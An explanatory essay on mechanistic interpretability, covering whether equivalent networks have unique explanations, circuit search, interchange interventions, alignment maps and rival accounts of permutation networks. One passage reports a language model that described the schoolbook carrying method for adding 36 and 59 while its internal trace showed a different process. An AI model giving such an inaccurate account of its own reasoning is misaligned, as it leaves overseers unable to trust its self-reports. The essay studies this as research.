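The two networks give the same output for every input: 0 when x is negative, x when it is between 0 and 1, and 1 when it is larger. The network on the left computes how far x falls short of 1, then subtracts the shortfall from 1. In the network on the right, one unit starts to rise at 0, and another cancels the rise from 1 onwards. Both use the fewest units possible, because the graph has two bends and a single unit can make only one, so which network is simpler depends on counting something other than units.

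| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden units | 2 | 2 |
| Non-zero weights and biases | 5 | 5 |
| Connections | 3 | 4 |
| Hidden layers | 2 | 1 |

Zhang and Bölcskei provide a complete set of rules for turning one ReLU network into an equivalent one. The rules come from Łukasiewicz logic, in which statements can have any truth value between 0 and 1. Leaving aside some degenerate cases, two ReLU networks with whole-number weights and biases compute the same function on inputs between 0 and 1 exactly when the axioms of this logic can turn one network's formula into the other's. Similar rules cover fractional and real weights. These rules establish which networks are equivalent, but they don't provide a way to choose the simplest.

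Many ReLU networks have no such rivals among networks with the same layout. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) proves that, for a non-negligible fraction of possible weights, reordering and rescaling are the only changes that preserve the function. This result doesn't cover the example above, because its two networks have different numbers of layers.

### The network in the box may be larger

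Even where a smallest network is unique, the network someone has actually trained may be a different one. Suppose a tanh network computes f(x) = tanh(x). One hidden unit is enough, but a network with two could do it in any of these ways:

- ½ tanh(x) + ½ tanh(x)
- 3 tanh(x) − 2 tanh(x)
- tanh(x) + 0·tanh(5x + 2)

In the first, the units all contribute to the output in the same direction; in the second, their contributions partly cancel; and in the third, one unit contributes nothing. A single-unit explanation fits the behaviour of all three perfectly, but it gives the correct number of active units only for the third. Farrugia-Roberts proved that all the equivalents of a network with redundant units form one connected set, so one can gradually change the weights from any of them to any other without affecting the output. If the function needs at most half of the available units, a path of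 no more than seven straight segments connects any two of these equivalents.

Exact redundancy has probability zero in a network with randomly chosen weights. But training doesn't choose weights at random, and Farrugia-Roberts suggests that it may favour redundant networks because they compute simple functions.

A tanh network without exact redundancy is already the smallest tanh network that computes its function on all inputs. The theorem guarantees a unique simplest explanation of that form, but this explanation is just the complete record of the network's own weights. Researchers who want a shorter one must therefore accept an approximate match or a limited set of inputs, and in those cases the theorem no longer guarantees that only one explanation will fit.

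### Counting the explanations of tiny networks

Méloux and colleagues investigated how many explanations fit under these looser conditions. They used networks small enough for them to check the candidates one by one. One network, trained to compute XOR, had two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. They searched for explanations in two ways.

The circuit-first search looked first for where in the network the computation could happen. It tested every possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network and running the circuit on its own. A circuit was perfect if it made no errors. For each perfect circuit, the search then tried to interpret every unit as a logic gate, by choosing a threshold and counting activations above it as 1 and those below it as 0. An interpretation was valid if each unit's gate was consistent with the gates that fed into it.

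The algorithm-first search started with a logical formula for XOR and looked for units whose activations could stand for the formula's intermediate values. It tested each candidate mapping with interchange interventions, which replace an internal value with the value it takes on another input. A mapping was perfect if the output always changed as the formula predicted.

The circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 explanations in total. The algorithm-first search covered only two formulas on this network and found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each.

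Network A from the earlier XOR example helps explain why one circuit can have so many interpretations. The activation of its first hidden unit is the number of inputs that are on, which is 0, 1 or 2. With a threshold of 0.5, the unit means "at least one", and with a threshold of 1.5, it means "both". Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit from another XOR network. In half of them, one first-layer unit means "not both" and the other means "neither". In the other half, these meanings are swapped because the thresholds are different.

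Part of this variety comes from requiring explanations to use logic gates. The unit in network A counts the inputs that are on, and both interpretations simplify this fact. Méloux and colleagues still consider them incompatible because both simplify it in the same way.

They repeated the searches on many networks, each trained on a single logic gate. The table gives the median number of explanations per network.

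| Units in each hidden layer | Circuit-first search | Algorithm-first search |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

The circuit-first figures are underestimates because these searches covered only circuits that leave out more than 30 per cent of the network. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one perfect mapping.

Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations for each gate. The decrease was significant up to four gates and levelled off after that. This is probably because a network that computes more gates has less unused capacity.

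More careful training helped much less. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to a much smaller error, slightly fewer algorithms fitted, but there were still several. Adding random noise to the training inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the total number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000. Even untrained networks that happened to compute a gate had more than one explanation.

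They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. It had two hidden layers of 128 units, followed by three much smaller layers. A search of the small final part alone found 3,209 circuits that reproduced its behaviour. Any working circuit in the earlier layers could continue into any of these, so if the whole network has a perfect circuit, it has at least 3,209.

### Does sparsity break the tie?

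Méloux and colleagues considered using Occam's razor to choose between explanations by preferring the sparsest circuit. They report that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation in their experiments. They also question whether having one more unit would be a good reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation.

Of the 56 formulas they tested on one of their XOR networks, four had perfect mappings. The shortest is "not both, and at least one", so a preference for short formulas would select it. But this formula maps onto the network in two ways. The same unit represents "not both" in each mapping, while either of two other units can represent "at least one". The two explanations have the same formula and use the same number of units, so we cannot choose between them by simplicity. Another of the four formulas is the shortest one with its intermediate values negated,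 so the totals include some relabellings as well as distinct explanations.

In 2026, experimenters repeated the circuit search on an XOR network with two hidden layers of two tanh units and also found ties. Several circuits had perfect accuracy on the four Boolean inputs, and many were not contained in one another. Two had the same number of connections but different wiring.

The experimenters then tried to distinguish between the leading circuits by adding random noise to the inputs and by multiplying them, for example replacing (0, 1) with (0, 10). In a network trained on noisy inputs, the two best circuits still performed too similarly to rank. In a network trained with almost no noise, the circuits differed more, but the ranking depended on the test. One circuit matched the network better under noise, and another did better on the multiplied inputs. Under some kinds of noise, a circuit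 computed XOR more reliably than the full network it was supposed to explain.

The uniqueness theorems make this outcome less surprising. If a tanh network has no redundant parts, every smaller circuit inside it must give different outputs from the full network on some inputs. Wider tests will then find faults in all of these circuits, and someone has to decide which faults matter. That decision depends on what the explanation is for, which we can't determine by counting connections.

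### Do larger networks have the same problem?

The networks in these experiments have only a handful of units, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models may be different. They argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at a larger scale should explain why. In their experiments, adding units increased the number of explanations and adding tasks reduced it. A language model has far more units and tasks, so these results don't show whether it would have more explanations or fewer.

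Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, exhaustively searched small groups of neurons in three language models, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. The test questions took two steps to answer. To name the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, for example, a model has to get from the tower to France, then to Paris. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and overwrote their activations with their values when the model is asked only for the country. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer, such as "France". Overwriting 12 random neurons never had this effect.

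Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of twelve neurons. Often a few neurons were enough to change the answer, and sometimes one was. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer alone. This happened mostly when the model only weakly preferred the right answer. It occurred in 13 of the 15 cases below a certain level of confidence, compared with 4 of the 13 above it. Yavuz describes this pattern as exploratory, having chosen the dividing line after seeing some of the results.

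The experiment shows that there may be several equally good demonstrations that changing particular neurons changes the answer. This is a weaker conclusion than that of Méloux and colleagues, because a group of neurons that can change an answer need not be the mechanism that normally produces it. Yavuz also cites a result closer to that of Méloux and colleagues. Chen and colleagues found circuits with different structures for the same task in large language models, including a very sparse one in which no single connection was indispensable.

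Other evidence from large networks is harder to interpret. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that circuit search methods can find a substantially different circuit when the examples that define a task are replaced with equivalent ones. This might mean that several circuits explain the behaviour equally well, or only that the methods are unreliable.

The explanation also depends on the choice of parts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits made of large components, such as attention heads and whole layers, with circuits made of individual neurons. The component circuits stayed much the same across examples of a task, but they also overlapped heavily between tasks. The neuron circuits were specific to their task but varied between examples. A researcher who wants a stable answer could describe the network in large parts, but would learn little about what distinguishes one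 task from another.

### When explanations become unique

If explanations are unique under some conditions, researchers could try to build or train networks that meet those conditions. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* varied the size, training and tasks of small networks that compute logical functions. Wider hidden layers produced many more equivalent circuits, as Méloux and colleagues also found. Training methods that encourage sparsity, such as a penalty on the total size of the weights, were only weakly associated with uniqueness, so making a network sparser does not reliably leave only one explanation.

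Task complexity predicted uniqueness much better. As tasks became simpler, the networks collapsed to one causal pathway but had more redundant circuits. Some circuits that count as rivals may therefore share the same causal pathway and differ only in parts that add nothing to it. Occam's razor is most useful in these cases, because one can delete the idle parts without choosing between different mechanisms.

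Researchers can change a model's behaviour by adding patterns called steering vectors to its activations. People sometimes treat a successful steering vector as the model's own representation of a trait, such as politeness. *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* proves that, under realistic conditions, many different vectors have the same effect on the outputs. In tests on several models, vectors with an added component at right angles to the original worked almost as well as the original.

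Suppose a model's output depends on two activations only through their sum, h₁ + h₂. Adding 1 to h₁, adding 1 to h₂, or adding ½ to each has the same effect. If the simplest change is the one that alters the fewest activations, the first two tie. If it is the one whose vector has the smallest Euclidean length, the third is simplest. Suppose that in another setting the output depends on h₁ − h₂. The same three changes raise this difference by 1, lower it by 1, and leave it unchanged, so we can tell them apart in that setting.

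The paper proves that steering vectors become identifiable under any of several extra conditions, including statistical independence, sparsity, agreement between layers, and validation in several environments. Testing a vector in a new environment can show that it is wrong, whereas assuming sparsity narrows the candidates but leaves the right one only if the model's representation is sparse.

### Finding the smallest circuit

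A network may have a single smallest circuit that nobody can find. A network with 100 hidden units has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) subsets of those units, far too many to check one at a time. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines whether there is a faster way to find the smallest circuit.

It is NP-complete to decide whether some circuit with at most a given number of units reproduces a network's output on one particular input. A proposed circuit is easy to check, but most computer scientists believe that no method can solve every problem of this kind without the time required growing extremely fast with the problem's size. If the circuit has to match the network on all inputs, the problem is harder still, since even checking a proposed circuit may involve a vast number of inputs.

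Even approximating the smallest circuit is hard. Under standard assumptions, no efficient method can guarantee a circuit at most a fixed number of units larger than the smallest, or at most an arbitrarily small percentage larger. The search remains hard when restricted to shallow networks or small circuits. Counting the circuits that work is also intractable. Méloux and colleagues counted the competing explanations for small networks, but one cannot expect to do the same for a large one.

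These results concern the worst case. Trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. They also point out that the single-input problem translates into a well-known logic problem, for which existing methods often work well in practice.

An easier goal is to find what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the output and contains at least one unit it cannot do without, but may also include any number of unnecessary units. One can find such a circuit quickly by removing units one at a time until the output changes, then putting the last one back. They argue that a widely used automated method, which removes each component whose loss makes little difference, is suited to finding such circuits and is unlikely to find the smallest. The result can also depend on the order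 of removal. If either of two units would be enough on its own, the method discards whichever it tries first and keeps the other.

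## Can looking inside the network settle what its behaviour leaves open?

Looking inside the two XOR networks can settle the question without any appeal to simplicity, because each network's hidden activations rule out the other's account. Researchers have also found evidence inside larger networks that the outputs could not provide. But in these networks they first have to decide which patterns of activation can represent a step in an algorithm. If they allow every pattern, almost any algorithm passes their tests, so they usually allow only simple patterns.

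### Reading the hidden activations

Nobody could detect the ether's state of rest, but anyone who has a neural network's weights can read any activation for any input, overwrite it, and run the rest of the network again. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that these observations are exact and these experiments are perfectly repeatable. They compare this to being a physicist who could see subatomic particles with the naked eye and move each atom at will.

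It was unclear which network the sealed XOR box contained only because nobody could open it. The table gives the activations of the two hidden units in each candidate network.

| x₁ | x₂ | Hidden units of A | Hidden units of B | Output of either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

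According to B's account, the hidden layer computes whether the first input is on and the second is off. This is true for (1, 0) and false for (0, 1), so the hidden activations would have to differ between those two inputs. In network A they are the same, so A cannot be computing this.

Network B has the same hidden activations for (0, 0), where neither input is on, and (1, 1), where both are. Its hidden layer therefore doesn't determine whether both inputs are on, or whether at least one is, so neither intermediate step of A's account takes place in B.

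This argument does not depend on which unit stands for which step, or on the threshold between "on" and "off", because any calculation from the activations gives the same result whenever the activations are the same.

### One behaviour, two mechanisms

Suppose we had applied Occam's razor to the two networks knowing only their outputs for zeros and ones. Network B has six non-zero weights and biases and A has seven, so B's account is simpler by that count. Since the outputs are identical, we would have to choose B's account for both networks, and we would be wrong about A. If we counted logical operations instead, we would choose A's account for both and be wrong about B.

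A better measure of simplicity would not help. If a rule uses only a network's outputs on a given set of inputs to choose one mechanistic account, it must choose the same account for any two networks with the same outputs on those inputs. If the two networks' mechanisms are incompatible, that account is false of at least one of them. This applies even to rules that have nothing to do with simplicity. The only way to avoid the error is not to name a mechanism, which is Sober's razor of silence.

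The argument does not show that the razor is usually wrong. If training produced networks like B a thousand times as often as networks like A, someone who always chose B's account would rarely be mistaken. But the razor's success would then depend on what training tends to produce, which we cannot learn by counting weights and biases.

Physicists could not make this check on the choice between Lorentz and Einstein. They have only one universe, so they cannot compare a world with an ether to one without and see that the same reasoning leads to the same answer in both. The imaginary worlds made of sound waves come closest, because someone outside such a world could see the fluid that its inhabitants had concluded was not there. With networks, we can make the comparison directly, because anyone can build A and B in a few lines of code.

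### Swapping activations

Reading activations can show that an account is false, but gives weaker evidence that one is true. A hidden unit might be active exactly when both inputs are on and still have no effect on the output. Researchers test whether a network uses the information it carries by changing an activation and seeing how the output responds.

The usual test is the interchange intervention. For network A, the candidate algorithm has two intermediate variables:

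P = x₁ or x₂

Q = x₁ and x₂

output = P and not Q

An alignment map specifies which activations stand for which variable. Here the first hidden unit, h₁, stands for P and the second, h₂, stands for Q. A's output is h₁ − 2h₂, and we count anything above 0.5 as 1 and anything else as 0. The test then has four steps:

1. Choose two inputs, a base and a source, such as (1, 1) and (0, 1).
2. Run the network on the source and record the activation to be swapped. For (0, 1), h₂ is 0.
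3. Run the network on the base, but overwrite h₂ with the recorded value. For (1, 1), h₁ is 2, so the output is 2 − 0 = 2, which counts as 1.
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm. P is 1 from the base and Q is 0 from the source, so the output is 1, and the two agree.

Without the swap, the network's output for (1, 1) is 0. The algorithm correctly predicts that changing h₂ alone will turn it into 1. The threshold is needed because swaps can produce outputs that never occur normally, such as 2 here.

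The score is called interchange intervention accuracy. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of arithmetic in a Llama model, defines it as the proportion of input pairs for which the network and the algorithm agree after the swap. Network A has 16 possible pairs of base and source and two units to swap, which makes 32 tests. The table shows the scores for three accounts of A.

| Account of network A | What stands for its variables | Tests passed |
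|---|---|---|
| At least one but not both | One hidden unit for each step | 32 of 32 |
| The first without the second, or the second without the first | One hidden unit for each step | 20 of 32 |
| One step that finds whether exactly one input is on | Both hidden units together | 16 of 16 |

B's account fails, for example, when the base is (0, 0), the source is (0, 1) and we swap h₁. The network's output becomes 1, but according to B's account it should stay at 0, because neither the base nor the source has the first input on and the second off. Choosing different activations to stand for the variables can't fix this, because A treats (0, 1) and (1, 0) identically, so no alignment map can pass more than 22 of the 32 tests.

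The third account has only 16 tests because it has only one variable. It passes them all, and would also pass them for network B. Each test replaces the whole hidden layer, and the output depends on nothing else, so the network gives the source's output. The account is true but doesn't explain how the hidden layer works. Researchers therefore have to read a perfect score together with the alignment map. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that agreement under interventions alone does not show where a network represents each variable. To find that out, researchers must also divide the network into separate blocks and assign each variable to one of them.

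Nor does a perfect score exclude every rival, since Méloux and colleagues found several algorithms with perfect scores in their trained XOR networks.

### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, made similar changes inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". It might first work out that Dallas is in Texas, or it might have memorised that Dallas goes with Austin. The researchers suppressed the features for Texas and activated features for California, which they had found by giving the model the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. The model then answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the intermediate step, because an answer that came only from a memorised link between Dallas and Austin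 would not depend on the state features. But they also found signs of the memorised shortcut working alongside the two-step route, so both accounts were partly right.

They also studied how the model adds 36 and 59. They first built a replacement model, in which 30 million features stand in for the neurons in some of the original's layers. They then traced which features influenced which others on the way to the answer, and found two main paths:

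- One path estimates the size of the result. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92.
- The other path deals with the last digits. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for a sum ending in 5.

The model answers 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked how it got there, the model described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. But the trace for the answer it had just given showed the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training data, and learns to do arithmetic by a separate process. In its summary of the research, Anthropic asks whether the steps a model writes down are the ones it took or a plausible argument for an answer it had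 already reached.

The two methods give the same answer for every pair of numbers, as long as the estimate is off by less than 5, so no list of correct sums could distinguish them. Someone who relied on simplicity might well have chosen the school method, which is a single short procedure and matches the model's own description.

The evidence for the two paths is reasonably good but incomplete. In one test, the model was completing a reference to volume 36 of a journal whose year of publication is the volume number plus 1959. When the researchers replaced the features for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" with those for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This confirms that the model uses these features, but it isn't evidence against carrying. The school method would also give 1998, since 9 + 9 is 18 and there is still a 1 to carry.

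A different swap would distinguish the two methods. Suppose we activated the features for last digits of 1 and 3, which add up to 4, while the network was adding 36 and 59. The school method would give 84, because there would be nothing to carry. The two-path method would give 94, the number closest to 92 that ends in 4.

Without such a test, the case against carrying depends mainly on the traces. The traces describe the replacement model, which only approximates the original, and Lindsey and colleagues treat them as hypotheses to test on the original. They report that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

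Other models may add differently. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found that several models represent numbers as points on a helix and add by manipulating the helix, which the paper compares to turning the dial of a clock. A point on a helix can record both a number's size and its place in a repeating cycle, such as the cycle of last digits. The helix could therefore be another description of something like the two paths, rather than a competing explanation.

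### When any algorithm fits any network

In network A, each step has its own hidden unit. A larger network may spread a variable over many neurons, each of which also contributes to other variables. Researchers therefore use an alignment map to convert a layer's activations into new coordinates, make the swap in those coordinates, and convert the result back. Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search, which leaves the network unchanged and trains the map until the swaps have the effects that the algorithm predicts. The map is normally linear, which here means that it rotates the axes used to measure the activations.

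Nothing in the definition of a successful alignment requires the map to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, investigated what happens if it can be any reversible function of a layer's activations. They proved that any algorithm for a task can then be aligned perfectly with any network, given five assumptions:

- One could list the possible inputs one by one, even if the list never ended. This is true of texts.
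- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron and leave at least one spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The argument relies heavily on the second assumption, that every input produces different activations in a layer. One can then, in principle, recover the input from the activations and calculate anything that depends on it, including the intermediate variables of an algorithm that the network has never used. The map can put such a variable in one coordinate and keep a record of the input in the others. After a swap, the new value usually conflicts with that record, so the network never produces the combination on its own. The map can therefore send the combination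 to activations that give the output the algorithm requires. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist.

Networks A and B both violate the second assumption, because each produces the same hidden activations for two different inputs. That is why looking inside them settled the question whichever map we choose.

Language models probably don't offer this advantage. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in models of the standard design, different prompts almost certainly produce different activations at the last position. The proof applies to models that start from random weights and use smooth functions in place of ReLU, and it still holds after any finite amount of ordinary training. In billions of comparisons on six language models, the researchers never found two prompts with the same activations. They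 also wrote a program that reconstructs a prompt exactly from the activations in one layer. So we can't expect to rule out an account of a language model by finding two prompts with identical activations, as we did with A and B.

### Alignments with untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues also tested how easily a computer can find misleading maps. In their first task, a network receives four short lists of numbers and has to output "true" if the first two lists are equal and the last two are equal, or if neither pair is equal. One candidate algorithm compares the lists within each pair, then compares the two results. They tried three kinds of map on a trained three-layer network.

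| Alignment map | What can stand for a variable | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A set of individual neurons | Generally the lowest accuracy |
| Linear | Directions among the activations | Accuracy falls sharply in the third layer |
| Non-linear | Almost any reversible pattern | Nearly perfect accuracy in every layer |

Someone using only linear maps would conclude that the network makes the comparisons early and no longer keeps them separate in the third layer. This pattern disappears with non-linear maps. The most complex maps even reached over 80 per cent accuracy on an untrained network with random weights. But even these maps stayed at about 50 per cent for an algorithm that copies the first list and does the rest in one step. Further experiments suggested that this was because the maps weren't powerful enough.

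The second task, which Kevin Wang and colleagues had earlier studied in GPT-2 small, was to predict which of two people receives something in a sentence. Sutter and colleagues used four Pythia models with between 31 million and 410 million weights. The candidate algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. Only the two larger models learned the task, but non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with all four. The alignment was perfect for every model before training, when the weights were still random. This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

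Simpler maps gave more believable results. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. A complex non-linear map scored almost perfectly throughout training, while the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's performance. But a linear map sometimes scored higher than the model on the task, so the map may have learned part of the task itself.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can find it from a limited number of examples or that the map will work on new ones. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, its accuracy was low. Testing on unfamiliar inputs can therefore expose some false alignments, but it may not expose them all, because the maps in the main experiments did work on new sentences of the same kind.

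### Simplicity as a limit on the maps

Researchers can prevent the theorem from applying by allowing only linear maps between an algorithm and the activations. But this still assumes a preference for simplicity, now for the simplest map rather than the simplest algorithm. If a network stores a variable non-linearly, researchers will miss it and may choose a false account that happens to have a linear map.

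Whether networks store information linearly is an empirical question, and the evidence is mixed. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols use clearly non-linear representations. It also reports that nobody had yet found a non-linear representation of a causal variable in a large pretrained language model. Hewitt's steering pattern is a more recent reason for caution, since its effect depends on how strongly one adds it. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear representations because of their own results, but say they cannot turn this intuition into a formal argument. They advise researchers to decide case by case.

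Akaike's argument about overfitting can favour the simpler of two alignment maps, though not the shorter of two behaviourally equivalent accounts, because the maps usually make different predictions about swaps that nobody has tried yet. A flexible map can fit the swaps used to train it by accident and then fail on others, as happened with the unfamiliar names. Preferring simpler maps can therefore improve predictions, and further experiments can show when that preference has misled researchers. Running the same search on an untrained network is an especially useful check. If researchers can find the algorithm there too with the same kind of map, finding it in the trained network is little evidence that training put it there.

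### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should state such premises openly. They count a high interchange score as validation, because it measures what happened when someone intervened. Identification, which means concluding that a particular mechanism was responsible, requires further assumptions, such as that the search for a map found a real alignment and not an accident of training. They cite an experiment by Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues in which changing activations along the direction that seemed to represent a feature had the expected effect, but so did changing them along a direction perpendicular to it.

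They propose that a paper on interpretability should:

- say in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim;
- name the strategy that is supposed to justify the claim;
- list the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each;
- test each main assumption, or say what result would count against it;
- explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions were false.

This follows the example of econometrics, where economists still disagree about causes but expect one another to state the assumptions their conclusions depend on. The claim that network A computes "at least one but not both" depends on three assumptions: the inputs are only zeros and ones, outputs above 0.5 count as 1, and the two hidden units are the only route from input to output. The formula shows that the last assumption is true. A claim about a language model might assume that the model represents the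 relevant variables linearly. Stating that assumption would let readers see that the conclusion relies on a kind of simplicity.

Lin and Liu examined ten well-known papers and found that none had a section on such assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five papers used a validation score to support a causal claim without separating the two, and three more partly did so. In a check of 30 papers, two people again found no such section and counted between 19 and 26 papers that substituted validation for identification. But they worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, so they couldn't see what the body of each paper contained. The ten-paper check is better evidence on this point, although one person did the coding and the papers weren't a random sample.

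Lin and Liu anticipate the objection that researchers would fill such sections with boilerplate, and suggest that reviewers look for assumptions that some result could contradict. They also argue that researchers who see interpretability as engineering rather than a science of causes could avoid the requirement by not using causal language.

### Does each network contain one true explanation?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe that interpretability has a definite target, because a network that generalises to new data already contains an explanation of its own behaviour. They call this the ur-explanation and define it as the idealised explanation of that behaviour in terms of the structures the network has learned. A researcher's explanation is "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that the activations it gives for each layer match the network's own. This is stricter than matching outputs. For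 example, B's formula gives the right outputs for network A on zeros and ones, but the wrong hidden activations.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that the ur-explanation is unique. They adapt an argument made famous by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. They apply it first to networks, which they say predict new data so well that their internal representations probably correspond to something in the world. They then apply it to researchers' explanations, arguing that it would be a strange coincidence if an explanation successfully predicted a network's activations layer by layer without roughly matching the ur-explanation.

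The second step is a good reason to trust an explanation that has passed such a test, but it doesn't show that no other explanation could pass. Lorentz's completed theory predicts measurements exactly as well as Einstein's, so the success of those predictions would be no miracle if either theory were true. An argument from success can therefore support what the two theories have in common.

One explanation of a network is certainly true, namely the complete record of its calculations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* notes that every circuit counts as an interpretation of itself, though not a very useful one. Anything shorter has to leave something out, and there is usually more than one way to do so. For network A, at least three accounts are true:

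- It counts the inputs that are on, and subtracts 2 if both are.
- It checks whether at least one input is on, and whether both are.
- It finds out whether exactly one input is on.

These accounts do not contradict one another, because each describes the same calculations in less detail than the one before. B's account does not belong with them, because it is false of A at every level of detail. Looking inside a network can therefore rule out many explanations and still leave more than one.

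If we insist on explanatory faithfulness, the first account is best, because it gives every activation exactly. But it is just A's formula in words. In a large network, demanding an ever closer match would lead back to the complete record, which nobody can use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation for a researcher depends on the purpose, and they quote a maxim by Dmitry Vaintrob: "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." They add that someone must also choose how to measure precision. The ur-explanation might still be unique, but its definition refers to learned structures, and deciding what counts as one raises the same question of precision.

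The perfect but incompatible algorithms that Méloux and colleagues found seem to count against a single true explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could reply that the test was too loose, because it translated each activation into 0 or 1 and so ignored differences between activations on the same side of a threshold. An explanation that had to predict the activations themselves might have fewer rivals. This reply is reasonable, but it supports longer and more detailed explanations, whereas Occam's razor would favour shorter ones. Méloux and colleagues suggest that people expect a single explanation partly because they like coherent stories and definite conclusions. Researchers can often find out whether a network computes "both" by looking inside it, without first settling whether it has only one true explanation.

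## How have researchers resolved rival accounts of the same trained network?

The closest counterpart to Lorentz and Einstein in interpretability is a dispute about small networks that multiply permutations. Two teams proposed different algorithms for these networks, even though they could read every weight. A third team settled most of the dispute by finding structure that both had missed. It tested its explanation by turning it into a proof about the network's accuracy. Simplicity was a criterion in that test, but only together with accuracy.

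### Multiplying permutations

A permutation is a way of rearranging things. Three cards in places 1, 2 and 3 have six permutations, including the one that leaves every card in place. The product xy of two permutations means doing y and then x, and it is also one of the six. If y swaps the cards in places 1 and 2, and x swaps those in places 2 and 3, then xy moves the card in place 1 to place 3. Such a collection is called a group, because any two members combine into another member and every member has one that undoes it. The six permutations of three cards form the group S₃, and the 120 permutations of five cards form S₅.

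The disputed networks take two members of S₅, x and y, and give a score to each of the 120 possible answers z. The highest score wins. Each hidden unit adds a number that depends on x to a number that depends on y, and applies ReLU:

score(z) = c(z) + Σᵢ uᵢ(z) · ReLU(lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y))

After training, the networks correctly answer nearly all of the 14,400 possible questions, so their answers give researchers little information beyond the multiplication table of S₅, which was already known.

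### Matrices or cosets?

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the networks work with matrices. For S₃, imagine the three places as the corners of an equilateral triangle. Each permutation is then a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which a 2×2 matrix describes, and multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined permutation. A translation of a group into matrices is called a representation, ρ, and it is irreducible if it doesn't split into smaller ones. S₅ has seven irreducible representations. On this account, a network does three things:

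1. It looks up the matrices ρ(x) and ρ(y).
2. It multiplies them in the hidden layer to get ρ(xy).
3. It scores each answer z by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(xy)ρ(z)⁻¹.

In S₃ the trace is 2 for the right answer, and 0 or −1 for wrong ones.

Chughtai and colleagues had good evidence for this. In their main network, two representations accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variation in the scores. The same two accounted for nearly all the variation in the input weights, and every active hidden unit belonged to one or the other. They also recovered the matrix ρ(xy) from the hidden activations. When they removed the part of the activations that carried the larger of these matrices, the network's error rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than the 4.79 it would get by guessing.

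In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and proposed an algorithm based on cosets. Two of the six permutations in S₃ leave the card in place 1 where it is, and they form a subgroup, a smaller group inside the larger one. Two more move that card to place 2, and the last two move it to place 3. These three pairs are cosets of the subgroup. One can also sort the permutations into pairs by which card they bring to place 3.

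A hidden unit can use both ways of sorting to check whether xy moves the card in place 1 to place 3. This happens when y moves the card to some place and x moves whatever is there to place 3. If the three places are assigned the numbers −2, 0 and 2, the unit takes the number of the place whose card x moves to place 3 and subtracts the number of the place to which y moves the card from place 1.

| | x fills place 3 from place 1 | from place 2 | from place 3 |
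|---|---|---|---|
| y takes the card to place 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| y takes the card to place 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| y takes the card to place 3 | −4 | −2 | 0 |

The result is zero exactly when xy takes the card from place 1 to place 3. If the unit is active, the network can rule out every answer that does so. ReLU also turns the negative results into zero, so other units have to cover those cases. With enough units of this kind, only one answer remains.

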